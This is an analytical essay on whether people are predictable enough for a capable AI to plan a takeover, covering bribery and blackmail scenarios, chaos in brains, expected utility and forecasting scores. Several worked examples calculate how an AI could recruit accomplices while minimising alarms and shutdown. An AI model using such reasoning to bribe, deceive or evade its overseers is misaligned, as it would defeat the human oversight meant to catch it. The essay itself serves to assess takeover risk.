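# Is Human Behaviour Predictable Enough for an AI to Plan Around?

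## What is the dispute about?

People who debate the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how predictable human behaviour is. Some of their arguments describe a system that is far more capable than any person and tries to gain power. These scenarios require people to react in certain ways, such as an official taking a bribe, an engineer believing a lie, or two governments failing to agree. The system would therefore have to plan around people, which means choosing actions based on how people are likely to respond. Critics answer that people are too varied and erratic for such plans to work. Others think a capable enough machine could predict people easily. The two sides often mean different things by "predictable".

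### The objection and its opposite

Put simply, the objection is that people want different things, so they react differently to the same event. Among a thousand people, some will help, some will resist, most will carry on as before, and a few will do something nobody had thought of. On this view, a plan that depends on all those choices requires facts that no planner can have, however clever.

Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) makes this case at length. He borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the way the world resists plans, and holds that other people are its greatest source. One of his examples is the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. By his account, informants, spies and senior officers each told the next person up what that person wanted to hear, and Vladimir Putin badly misjudged whether Ukrainians would fight. In another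 example, American public health bodies had vast expertise and computing power but could not get the public to wear masks. He also cites Uber and Lyft drivers, who were managed by software and colluded to set off price surges. Elkus complains that in stories of AI catastrophe, human vanity, greed and unreason only ever help the machine, when they should also hinder it.

Elkus admits that none of this can "decisively refute" the stories. That seems right, and the examples are weaker than they look, because they are all failures and it would be just as easy to list bribes that worked. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that hackers and scammers already steal huge sums through extortion, bribery and blackmail entirely online.

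The strong opposing claim is that a sufficiently capable system would have anticipated whatever people might do. Its supporters picture a machine that does an hour's thinking every second, follows a thousand trains of thought at once and has read everything people ever put online. They argue that it would already have considered any plan to stop it and prepared a countermeasure. A reader commenting on Understanding AI, a site that covers the technology, goes further, claiming that with enough computing power the machine would run a perfect simulation of any complex system and read off the result.

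The most extreme version is a piece of folklore in which an AI in a sealed box makes a remark to its guard. The remark slightly changes the guard's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, who retell the story in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), call it ridiculous because tiny differences along the way would grow until nobody could foresee the outcome. They also say that few people's worries rest on the story, and admit in a note that they never found it in writing. Refuting it therefore does little to answer the serious arguments.

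The strong claim can also be read in two ways. An AI could anticipate every plausible human move without knowing which one people will make, just as a chess player can prepare an answer to each sensible reply without knowing which is coming. Some people who make the claim mean only that the AI would have listed what people might do, judged how likely each action was and prepared for it. This is much easier to believe than the claim that it could simulate people perfectly.

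### Where takeover arguments run into it

A takeover plan is an AI system's plan to gain control that people could not take back. In many versions the system has no body and must rely on people to act for it, at least at first. Elkus retells one scenario from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which the machine recruits people in positions of trust by persuasion, bribery and blackmail. Some refuse, but enough give in, and governments catch on too late. In another scenario, from the online forum LessWrong, an AI wins the cooperation of China and Iran and spreads discord among Western states so that they cannot act together.

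In these stories, people help the AI, fail to notice what it is doing, or notice but fail to unite against it. To recruit accomplices, the AI needs only a few of the many people it approaches to accept, and it may not matter much which ones do. Staying hidden is harder, because one person who notices and gets others to listen may be enough to end the plan.

The post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* records an argument between two friends on this point. One argued that software stays open to an attack until somebody repairs it, whereas people adapt to new tricks, or even to events that merely seem odd to them, and society pushes back. The other, who wrote the post, answered that human beings have taken over nations before, and that an AI could support many human proxies, drop those who got nowhere and give more support to those who made progress, so the outcome wouldn't depend on any one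 person's choice. This reply addresses the worry about individuals better than the worry about society, because many proxies at work in many places also give the rest of the world more to notice.

People who think these scenarios through have to take a position. In the tabletop exercises associated with the forecast *AI 2027*, players must at one point decide how persuasive the AI systems are. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, written by someone who has run a number of these games, suggests that most players set the level too low. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, says the book leaves open, among other questions, whether a misaligned AI (one with aims its makers did not intend) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

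### The main parties

Heninger and Johnson (2023) stress the limits on prediction in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, arguing that some human behaviour may be unforeseeable for any intelligence, which might make people harder to manipulate. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as a matter of prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, and stress the power to steer the world towards a chosen outcome. A third position accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they protect anyone. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* takes this position, and another commenter at Understanding AI thinks an AI whose predictions were far from perfect could still wipe out humanity.

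These parties disagree less than the titles suggest. Heninger and Johnson accept that a system's statistics can stay predictable when its particular movements do not. In the AI Impacts piece, they also doubt that people aided by narrower AI tools could compete successfully with a superintelligence, which they define as a system of arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics. They argue that its advantage over people would be smaller than one might expect, but they do not claim it would be close to zero.

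Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known illustration does not depend on perfect foresight. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* points out that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The example is about people predicting a machine, and it leaves open what a machine could predict about people. It is relevant to the dispute because of a further idea, that a strong enough player reaches its goal whichever replies the opponent chooses. This is true in chess, but chess has fixed rules and a board that both players can see in full, and Elkus objects that nobody who deals with people has either.

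### Four questions and a bakery

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: whether anyone can predict a single person, a group, or a chain of events, and whether a plan needs any of these predictions. The questions can have different answers. For example, a baker with a thousand people living nearby cannot say who will come in tomorrow, yet she orders about the right amount of flour.

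Individual prediction means predicting what one particular person will do. Suppose a baker wants to predict whether her neighbour Mr Hall will buy bread this Tuesday. If she knows nothing about him, the best she can do is use the base rate, which is how often something happens in a group as a whole. If 300 of her thousand neighbours come in on an ordinary Tuesday, she should put the chance that Mr Hall will come at 30 per cent. Once she learns that he is away, or that he has come every Tuesday for ten years, she can adjust her estimate. A base rate requires a record of past cases, such as the baker's years of Tuesdays, so a planner attempting something that nobody has ever done would have to borrow base rates from events that are only somewhat similar.

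Aggregate prediction means saying what share of a group will do something, or how the group's average will change. The baker needs only this kind of prediction to place her order. She can get the figure of 300 right without being able to name a single customer in advance. The differences between people don't undermine her forecast, at least as long as those differences roughly cancel out and no street party or snowstorm shifts everyone's behaviour the same way on the same day.

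Success at one kind of prediction is weak evidence of success at the other. The usual measure for individual prediction is correlation, written r, which shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from -1 to 1. At 1 the pairs of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, at -1 on a falling one, and at 0 they have no linear relation. To calculate r, one finds how far each number is above or below its own set's average, multiplies the two results in each pair, averages the products, and divides by the standard deviations of both sets (the standard deviation is the common measure of spread around an average). The square of r is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation and an r of 0.2 for only 4 per cent.

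Suppose the baker guesses how many loaves each of four regulars will buy in a week, and keeps the same guesses for two weeks.

| Customer | Baker's guess | Bought in week one | Bought in week two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tom | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ruth | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Paul | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Correlation with the guess | | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a shopkeeper orders bread each week by predicting how much each customer will buy. In the first week, she is wrong about every customer and her predictions have zero correlation with what they buy, but her errors cancel out and she orders exactly the right amount. In the second week, she ranks the customers perfectly by how much they will buy, but her predictions are too low and she runs out of bread halfway through. So a poor correlation for individuals doesn't prove that a group is unpredictable, and even a perfect one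 doesn't guarantee an accurate total.

Heninger and Johnson's strongest claim in the AI Impacts piece is about predicting individuals. They argue that where a brain behaves chaotically, nobody can say what that particular brain will do, though it may still be possible to give probabilities for what it might do. They add that these probabilities might themselves shift unpredictably, and they leave open whether that happens. The public's refusal of masks, in Elkus's essay, is by contrast a failure to predict aggregate behaviour. If it shows anything about the limits of planning, chaos in individual brains is not obviously the reason.

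Predicting a chain of events is a different problem, because each link depends on the one before. Whether the bakery will still be on its corner in ten years may depend on whether a supermarket opens, which may depend on one councillor's vote, which may depend on a quarrel that has not happened yet. Some links depend on a single person's decision, so individual differences no longer average out as they do in a large group. The folk story about the guard's tone of voice is absurd because it requires predicting a long chain of this sort exactly. A machine might still be able to guess how a guard will react to an offer of money.

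The remaining question is how much prediction a plan needs. The baker can put a second batch in the oven at eleven if the morning goes well, and she can freeze what she does not sell. She can also take orders the evening before, which changes the situation so that she hardly has to forecast at all. These measures make Mr Hall's choices matter less, though he is no more predictable than before. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* makes a similar argument about control in general, that someone who can steer away from the regions where small errors grow large does not need perfect measurements.

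*Why I don't believe in doom* predicts that AI systems as capable as people will exist but doubts that one could take over the world, because doing so is not that easy. A commenter replies that almost any plan can go wrong, and that what matters is how likely it is to fail. A baker deciding how many rolls to make can plan on that basis, because her customers have no reason to mislead her and a bad guess leaves her with only a tray of stale rolls. An AI planning a takeover would be dealing with people who might lie to it or set traps for it, and if they caught it early, it might not get another attempt.

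## Must a planner know what people will do, or only how likely it is?

A planner can choose well without knowing what anyone will do, as long as it has a fair idea of how likely each response is and how much each would matter. Expected utility theory is the standard account of such choices. For each action, the planner lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. When the numbers are amounts of money, the total is the expected value.

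The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, a dry walk without it is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it. She can decide this without knowing whether it will rain, or even the exact chance of rain. With these values, the umbrella is the better choice whenever that chance is above one half, so forecasts of 0.6 and 0.95 lead to the same action.

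The values matter as much as the forecast. If the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and the free walk 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order and the chance of rain is still 0.6, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. Similarly, a planner that puts a small penalty on being caught will take chances that a more cautious one would refuse, even if both assign the same probabilities to what people will do.

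An official's willingness to help may depend on what the planner offers him, whereas the chance of rain doesn't depend on what the walker carries. The theory allows for this because it uses the probability of each outcome given the action. A planner dealing with people therefore needs to estimate how likely each response is for each action it might take.

### Branches, blind plans and waiting

A planner doesn't need probabilities when one action turns out better than another whatever happens. Philosophers say that the better action dominates the other, and the planner can take it. This reasoning fails when the action affects what happens. For example, an employer saves money by not paying a night guard, whether or not the guard is loyal, but the guard's loyalty may depend on his wages.

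Computer scientists who write planning programs have studied how to act on incomplete knowledge. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022) distinguishes conformant plans, which the planner carries out without observing anything, from conditional plans, which branch depending on what the planner observes. In a standard puzzle in the field, one of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in the toilet makes its contents safe. Dunking both is a conformant plan, because it works without the planner finding out which package holds the bomb. People treat the weather similarly. As a commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post points out, they try to forecast it better, but they also develop ways of handling whatever weather comes.

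With people, a planner will more often need branches, such as "if she refuses, ask her colleague". *Planning for Contingencies* describes a program called Cassandra that builds them. When its plan depends on one outcome of something uncertain, Cassandra copies the goal for every other outcome and plans for each copy separately. It also has to make sure that no branch relies on another branch's outcome. For instance, the plan for a refusal can't use a key that only a willing helper would have handed over.

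A planner can work without probabilities. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) uses a model in which a belief is the set of all states the world might be in. After acting, the planner replaces that set with every state the action could have led to, then removes any states that don't fit what it observes. A conformant plan must reach the goal with certainty, despite any uncertainty about the starting state or the effects of the planner's actions.

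The number of possibilities a planner must track grows quickly with the number of people. If each clerk might help with a request, refuse it or report it, ten clerks give 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Bonet and Geffner prove that tracking beliefs in this way is intractable in the worst case. They split a problem into smaller ones, which works well when only a few facts matter to each part. With an approximate version of this method, their program plays Minesweeper and Battleship in real time. A planner could do something similar with people whose choices hardly affect one another, but this would be much harder in an office where everybody talks to everybody.

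More computing cannot extend the guarantee beyond the responses on the list, so a clerk who does something the planner never considered can break a plan that was supposed to be certain. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* also mentions methods that settle for less than certainty. They look for the plan most likely to succeed, or for any plan whose probability of success passes a set threshold, so they do need probabilities.

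A planner can also wait to learn more. If the walker with the umbrella could get a perfect forecast before leaving, she would carry the umbrella only on wet days. With the original values, she would average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 instead of 5, so the forecast is worth up to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports I. J. Good's 1967 proof that someone who maximises expected utility will always look at evidence that might bear on the decision if looking has no downside. Gathering evidence about people usually does have a downside, because it can reveal the planner's interest. A guard who hears an odd question about his debts, for example, learns that someone is interested in them.

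### Being right on average

If a plan depends on probabilities, they have to be good ones. One test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70 per cent of the things a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance should happen. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster can pass it without knowing who will do what. The baker from the previous section, whose thousand neighbours include 300 customers on an ordinary day, would be perfectly calibrated if she gave every neighbour a 30 per cent chance of coming.

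Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that catches this. He worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a measure that forecasters couldn't improve by saying something other than what they thought. For events that either happen or don't, the usual modern version is

Brier score = the average of (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0 and the worst possible ones score 1. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.)

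The baker gets her best expected score by saying what she believes. Brier remarked that a forecaster who states certainties without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Suppose the baker believes that the chance of seeing Mr Hall is p, but says q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her choice of q doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p.

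Statisticians can also split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping all the forecasts that gave the same probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability forecast for each group and how often the event happened in it, so a low number is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, and a high number is good. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It measures how hard the problem was and doesn't depend on the forecaster. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination", which are clearer names.

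Now suppose the baker has 250 regulars, of whom 225 come in on a given day, and 750 other neighbours, of whom 75 do. She might forecast in three ways.

| What the baker says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for regulars, 0.1 for the rest | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for regulars, 0.2 for the rest | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

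In the last row she is badly calibrated, yet she scores much better than in the first because she can tell her regulars from everyone else. Her mistake is also easy to fix. Brier's paper has a real example, a set of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more, it rained only half the time, and when they put it below 20 per cent, it rained 7 per cent of the time. They had sorted the days fairly well but attached the wrong numbers, so anyone who knew their record could have corrected the forecasts. Knowing the record of the baker who says 0.3 for everyone wouldn't help in the same way, because her forecasts don't separate regulars from other customers.

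A forecaster can be close to calibrated and still leave most of the uncertainty in place. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives an example of 64 forecasts with a reliability of only 0.012, where 0 is perfect calibration. Their resolution is 0.061 against an uncertainty of 0.249, so the forecasts removed about a quarter of the uncertainty.

All three of the baker's methods give a total of 300, so she would order the same amount of flour whichever she used. The choice of method would matter if she wanted to find a customer she could trust to look after the shop.

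### Five people, one yes

Suppose a planner needs one of five people to agree to something. Each will agree with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 0.83. The planner can be fairly confident that someone will agree, even though each person will probably refuse and it doesn't know who will agree.

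This assumes that a refusal does the planner no harm, which is rarely true when the request is improper. Suppose instead that the planner approaches the five people in turn and stops when someone agrees, and that anyone who refuses raises an alarm with probability 0.2. Each person approached then agrees (0.3), refuses and raises the alarm (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), or refuses and keeps quiet (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56). The planner gets to the next person only after a quiet refusal.

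| Person | Chance of getting this far | Agrees here | Raises the alarm here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.094 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| Total | | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The planner succeeds before any alarm about 64 per cent of the time, an alarm comes first about 30 per cent of the time, and everyone refuses quietly in the remaining 6 per cent or so. Asking people in turn is itself a conditional plan, and it works better than writing to all five at once. That would give only a 42 per cent chance of at least one yes and no alarm, because someone might still report the request after another person had agreed.

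Each approach has a 0.30 chance of agreement and a 0.14 chance of an alarm, so it is worth making only if an alarm would be less than about 2.1 times as bad as an agreement would be good. That ratio is the same for every person on the list, so if an alarm would be worse than that, the planner shouldn't approach anyone.

The alarms also make it useful to know who is more likely to agree. Suppose the average is still 0.3, but one of the five would agree with probability 0.9 and the other four with probability 0.15 each. If refusals have no consequences, the chance of at least one yes is 0.95 in any order, so this knowledge doesn't help the planner. If refusals can raise an alarm, a planner that knows whom to ask first succeeds 93 per cent of the time, and one that asks in random order succeeds 71 per cent of the time. The claim that a planner "only needs the odds" is therefore true when refusals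 are harmless but misleading when they can raise an alarm, and predicting individuals helps more as the damage from a wrong approach grows.

All these figures also depend on the five people deciding independently, and perhaps they don't. The office might be in a rebellious mood half the time, when each person would agree with probability 0.6, and nobody would agree the rest of the time. Each person would still agree 30 per cent of the time, so a planner that assigns each a probability of 0.3 would still be perfectly calibrated. But even with no alarms, the chance that at least one agrees would fall from 0.83 to 0.49, because extra candidates help much less when they all refuse for the same reason.

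### Ten steps and a second try

Only one of the five people had to succeed, but many plans need every step to work. If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of success. People who say that takeover plans have too many steps to work are relying on this multiplication.

A planner that can retry each step does far better, even though it predicts people no more accurately. With one independent retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A ten-step plan then succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

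But the planner may not get a second try, and a second try may not be independent of the first. An attempt often fails for a reason that is still there the next day. An engineer who turned down a bribe because she is honest will probably turn down the next one. Suppose that half of the failures at each step have a lasting cause that makes a retry useless, and that a retry works nine times out of ten after the other half. Each step then succeeds 94.5 per cent of the time, and the whole chain about 57 per cent. A different approach through a different person might avoid the lasting cause, if the planner has one ready and knows why the first attempt failed.

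A failed attempt can also prevent a retry. If each failure raises an alarm with probability 0.2 and an alarm ends the plan, a plan of ten steps, each with one otherwise independent retry, succeeds about 75 per cent of the time instead of 90. Some steps allow no retry at all. A vote may happen only once, and nobody can make the engineer forget an attempted bribe.

But shared causes sometimes help a plan. If a single hidden fact, such as whether a company's staff trust their manager, determines whether all ten steps work, the steps succeed or fail together and the whole chain works 90 per cent of the time with no retries. Multiplying the ten 0.9s is correct only if each is the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones did. Someone who multiplies ten separate estimates to show that a plan is hopeless is therefore assuming that the steps are independent, and someone who counts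 on retries to rescue the plan makes the same assumption about the retries.

### What Stockfish can and cannot show

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the chess program Stockfish seems to offer a way to plan without these calculations. A weaker player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily foresee the result. If a strong enough player wins whatever the other side does, nobody has to estimate the chance of each reply. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this idea to AI systems that act in the world, arguing that the smarter they are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do and the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their goals.

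A footnote there addresses how anyone can be more confident about the result of a chess game than about the moves, when the moves completely determine the result. According to the footnote, no mind can see all the consequences of the rules, but the stronger player knows more of them. A surprising move from the stronger player is therefore evidence of something the weaker one has missed. This seems right, and it applies well beyond chess. For example, a patient may have no idea what a surgeon will do next and still expect the operation to succeed.

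The patient's confidence comes from the surgeon's record, though, and a chess player's confidence in Stockfish comes from a very long record of games between strong programs and people. These records provide base rates, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to take control of a society. The comparison therefore shows that such confidence is possible, but not that it is justified in this case.

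Chess also makes things unusually easy for the stronger player because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Stockfish may fail to foresee a move, but it never faces one that the rules don't allow. People have hidden intentions, and a person who is losing can walk away, call for help or change the rules. In games with hidden information, an opponent may also deliberately choose at random, which leaves no pattern to exploit. The starting position matters too. Stockfish couldn't checkmate a beginner if it started with only its king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

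One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post tries to show that a large enough gap in intelligence is decisive outside games too. He imagines a ruthless genius in sole, unsupervised charge of a hospital ward, who would get his way whatever the patients did. He no doubt would, but the example assumes he already controls the ward, and the question is how he would get that control. Another commenter's point seems more useful. People who keep watching a situation and correcting it can cancel out a clever intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design, unless the intervention disables them. On that view, an AI that could keep observing and adjusting would be much more dangerous than one that had to set events in motion and could not intervene again.

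### When the odds are guesses

Every calculation so far has used probabilities that somebody supplied. If nobody had made the request in the five-person example before, a planner would have no record to take the 0.3 from.

The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction that people still use for this problem. By Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, "risk" means a situation in which one knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. "Uncertainty" means a situation in which one doesn't know this, usually because it is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group of similar cases to count. (This is a different use of the word from the one in the Brier score, where uncertainty is calculated from a known base rate.)

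A planner can do every calculation in this section correctly and still be badly wrong about its prospects if its estimates of the probabilities are wrong. If the five people would each agree with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of success before an alarm drops from 64 to 29 per cent, and the chance that an alarm comes first rises from 30 to 52 per cent. If the steps in the ten-step chain succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, the chain without retries works 11 per cent of the time instead of 35.

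Knight thought the distinction made less difference to behaviour than one might expect. He argued that people facing a single case turn their opinion into something like odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. He also thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by almost any common feature, which gives some support to a planner that borrows its base rates from roughly similar events. But he thought a sensible person treats a decision as one of many, whose losses and gains will even out, only if it doesn't put their whole fortune or life at stake. An AI that expected people to shut it down if they caught it would face a decision with such stakes.

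When no single probability seems justified, some philosophers have suggested using a set of probabilities and judging each action by its worst expected result within the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule Maxmin-EU and describes it as "arguably much too cautious". Suppose our planner thinks that the chance of agreement is either 0.1 or 0.3, that success is worth 1, and that an alarm costs 1. Approaching the five people in turn is worth about 0.34 if the chance is 0.3, and about −0.23 if it is 0.1. A planner following Maxmin-EU would therefore leave them alone. A planner with the same information that gives the two possibilities equal weight would get an average of about 0.06 and approach them.

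The planner that goes ahead can also learn, since each quiet refusal makes the lower figure more likely. With these numbers it should stop after three quiet refusals, because a fourth approach would have a slightly negative expected value. But this works only because the planner began with definite weights for the two possibilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. So the advice to wait and learn more loses its guarantee when a planner's beliefs are imprecise, which is when it would most want to follow that advice.

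This protects people less than it might seem to. An AI system that doesn't know its chances may hold back from a plan that would have worked, but it may also try one that a better-informed planner would have rejected. Its ignorance doesn't change what the five people would have done.

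## Is there a limit that no intelligence could pass?

A planner with poor probabilities can often improve them by collecting more data or thinking harder. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits how far this can improve some predictions, however intelligent the planner is. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so two nearly identical beginnings soon lead to quite different results. If people's brains work like this, some of what they do may be impossible for anyone to predict.

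### From Laplace to pinball

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. For such a mind, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson object that nearly perfect knowledge of the present doesn't always allow nearly perfect prediction, though they don't dispute that the laws of nature might fix the future. Someone who knows the speed of a thrown ball to within one per cent can say roughly where it will land, but in a chaotic system a small error keeps growing until the forecast is no better than a guess.

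The next step in the argument is that some error always remains. Instruments have limited precision, computers round their numbers, and outside influences get in. Better equipment reduces these errors, but it can't remove all thermal noise or overcome Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how fast it is moving. Chaos then makes the remaining error grow exponentially. The argument needs both premises, because a small error would stay small without this growth, and a planner could always see further ahead by measuring better if every error could be removed.

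In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm apart. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected spot, it meets the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the next disk, the gap between the expected and actual paths is at least five times as wide. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better cameras might predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than people can, but it would also fail by the twelfth.

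AI Impacts contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe and chess. Most children learn to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, so a cleverer player has nothing left to gain. In chess, people are far from perfect play, and machines have overtaken them. Extra intelligence helps much more in chess than in pinball, and the dispute is partly about whether dealing with people is more like chess or pinball.

### What better measurement buys

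The usual formula for how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is the prediction horizon, or how long a forecast stays useful. δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from exponential growth, since the error after time t is δe^(λt) and T is the time at which it reaches Δ. 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows about 2.7-fold.

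Because the prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, extra precision extends it very little. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, Lyapunov times, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only 13.8.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple equation. An object's position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. If the forecaster gets the starting point wrong by a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast lasts 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it to 74 seconds. Even measuring down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, makes the forecast last only 3.14 times as long as the original 49 seconds. These results fit the formula well, with a Lyapunov time of about 1.8 seconds.

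AI Impacts gives a Lyapunov time of typically less than a second for chaos in neurons. If that is right, measuring a brain a thousand times more precisely would add less than seven seconds of foresight. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives two of the measurements behind the figure, both as the time an error takes to double.

| System | Time for an error to double | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better |
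|---|---|---|
| Connected neurons from a guinea pig | 0.005 to 0.01 seconds | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds |
| Human brain during an epileptic seizure | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds |
| The simple equation | about 1.25 seconds | about 12.5 seconds |
| Pinball between three disks | about 0.4 bounces | about 4 bounces |

AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second. That conclusion treats the Lyapunov time as the prediction horizon, but the horizon is usually several times longer. If the copy starts with an error one hundred-millionth of the size that matters, the error must double about 27 times to reach that size. This takes roughly a fifth of a second at the guinea pig's rate but 8 to 13 seconds at the seizure rate. The correction makes little difference to a planner, because ten seconds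 of foresight is no more useful than one second for a plan that takes a year.

### Is a brain like the weather?

Heninger and Johnson's main comparison is with the weather. Computer models forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical average for that place. (*Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days.) Yet a farmer in England can safely plan on July being warmer than January, because the averages stay steady.

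The same may hold for people, and AI Impacts gives other reasons why they are often predictable. The parts of the brain that matter for a given action may not be behaving chaotically at the time. People also have similar brains, so they can predict others by imagining themselves in their place. AI Impacts suggests that the rules of thumb people form this way may, like historical weather records, stay useful further into the future than any detailed simulation. An AI system has no human brain to draw on, but it could still learn these rules of thumb or find better ones.

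A chaotic system's statistics aren't guaranteed to be steady either. Some chaotic systems are multistable, which means they can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. According to AI Impacts, chaos in the brain is often of this kind. If that carried over to behaviour, years of cooperation from a colleague might be a poor guide to next month, because something too small to notice could have tipped him into another pattern. It is unclear how often this happens to people's habits.

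The evidence for chaos is strongest in single cells and small networks. Neurons from a spiny lobster can switch between regular and chaotic firing. When experimenters flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and people, the response was regular below 9 flashes a second. At faster rates only every second response was the same, then only every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second the response was chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smells normally fires chaotically, but it becomes regular when the animal meets a smell it has learned. This counts against the idea that chaos makes people's reactions unpredictable, but the evidence comes from only one part of the rabbit brain.

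The evidence for chaos is much weaker for the whole human brain. Electrodes on the head can record its electrical activity, but each one picks up millions of neurons at once. Researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. Recordings made during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, but they are little guide to the brain of someone deciding whether to take a bribe. AI Impacts points out that noise would also make a brain hard to predict. Its account largely follows a 2003 review article, and its writers say they have little expertise on some of the scales they discuss, so it is better read as an informed overview than as a test of the claim.

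Other accounts also leave open whether the brain is chaotic. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, reports that scientists have looked for chaos by disturbing a single neuron and watching how quickly the effect spreads to others, but that the matter is "still a debate". Irregular firing isn't enough to show chaos, because the test is whether slightly different starting states lead to very different outcomes. The Max Planck Society's *Thinking too complicated?* describes a mathematical model whose impulses seem to follow no order, and explains that Marc Timme and his collaborators still had to ask how unpredictable it really was. Nautilus' *Your brain is on the brink of chaos* reports that many scientists deliberately leave chaos out of their brain models because it would let noise spread without limit and corrupt the information the brain handles.

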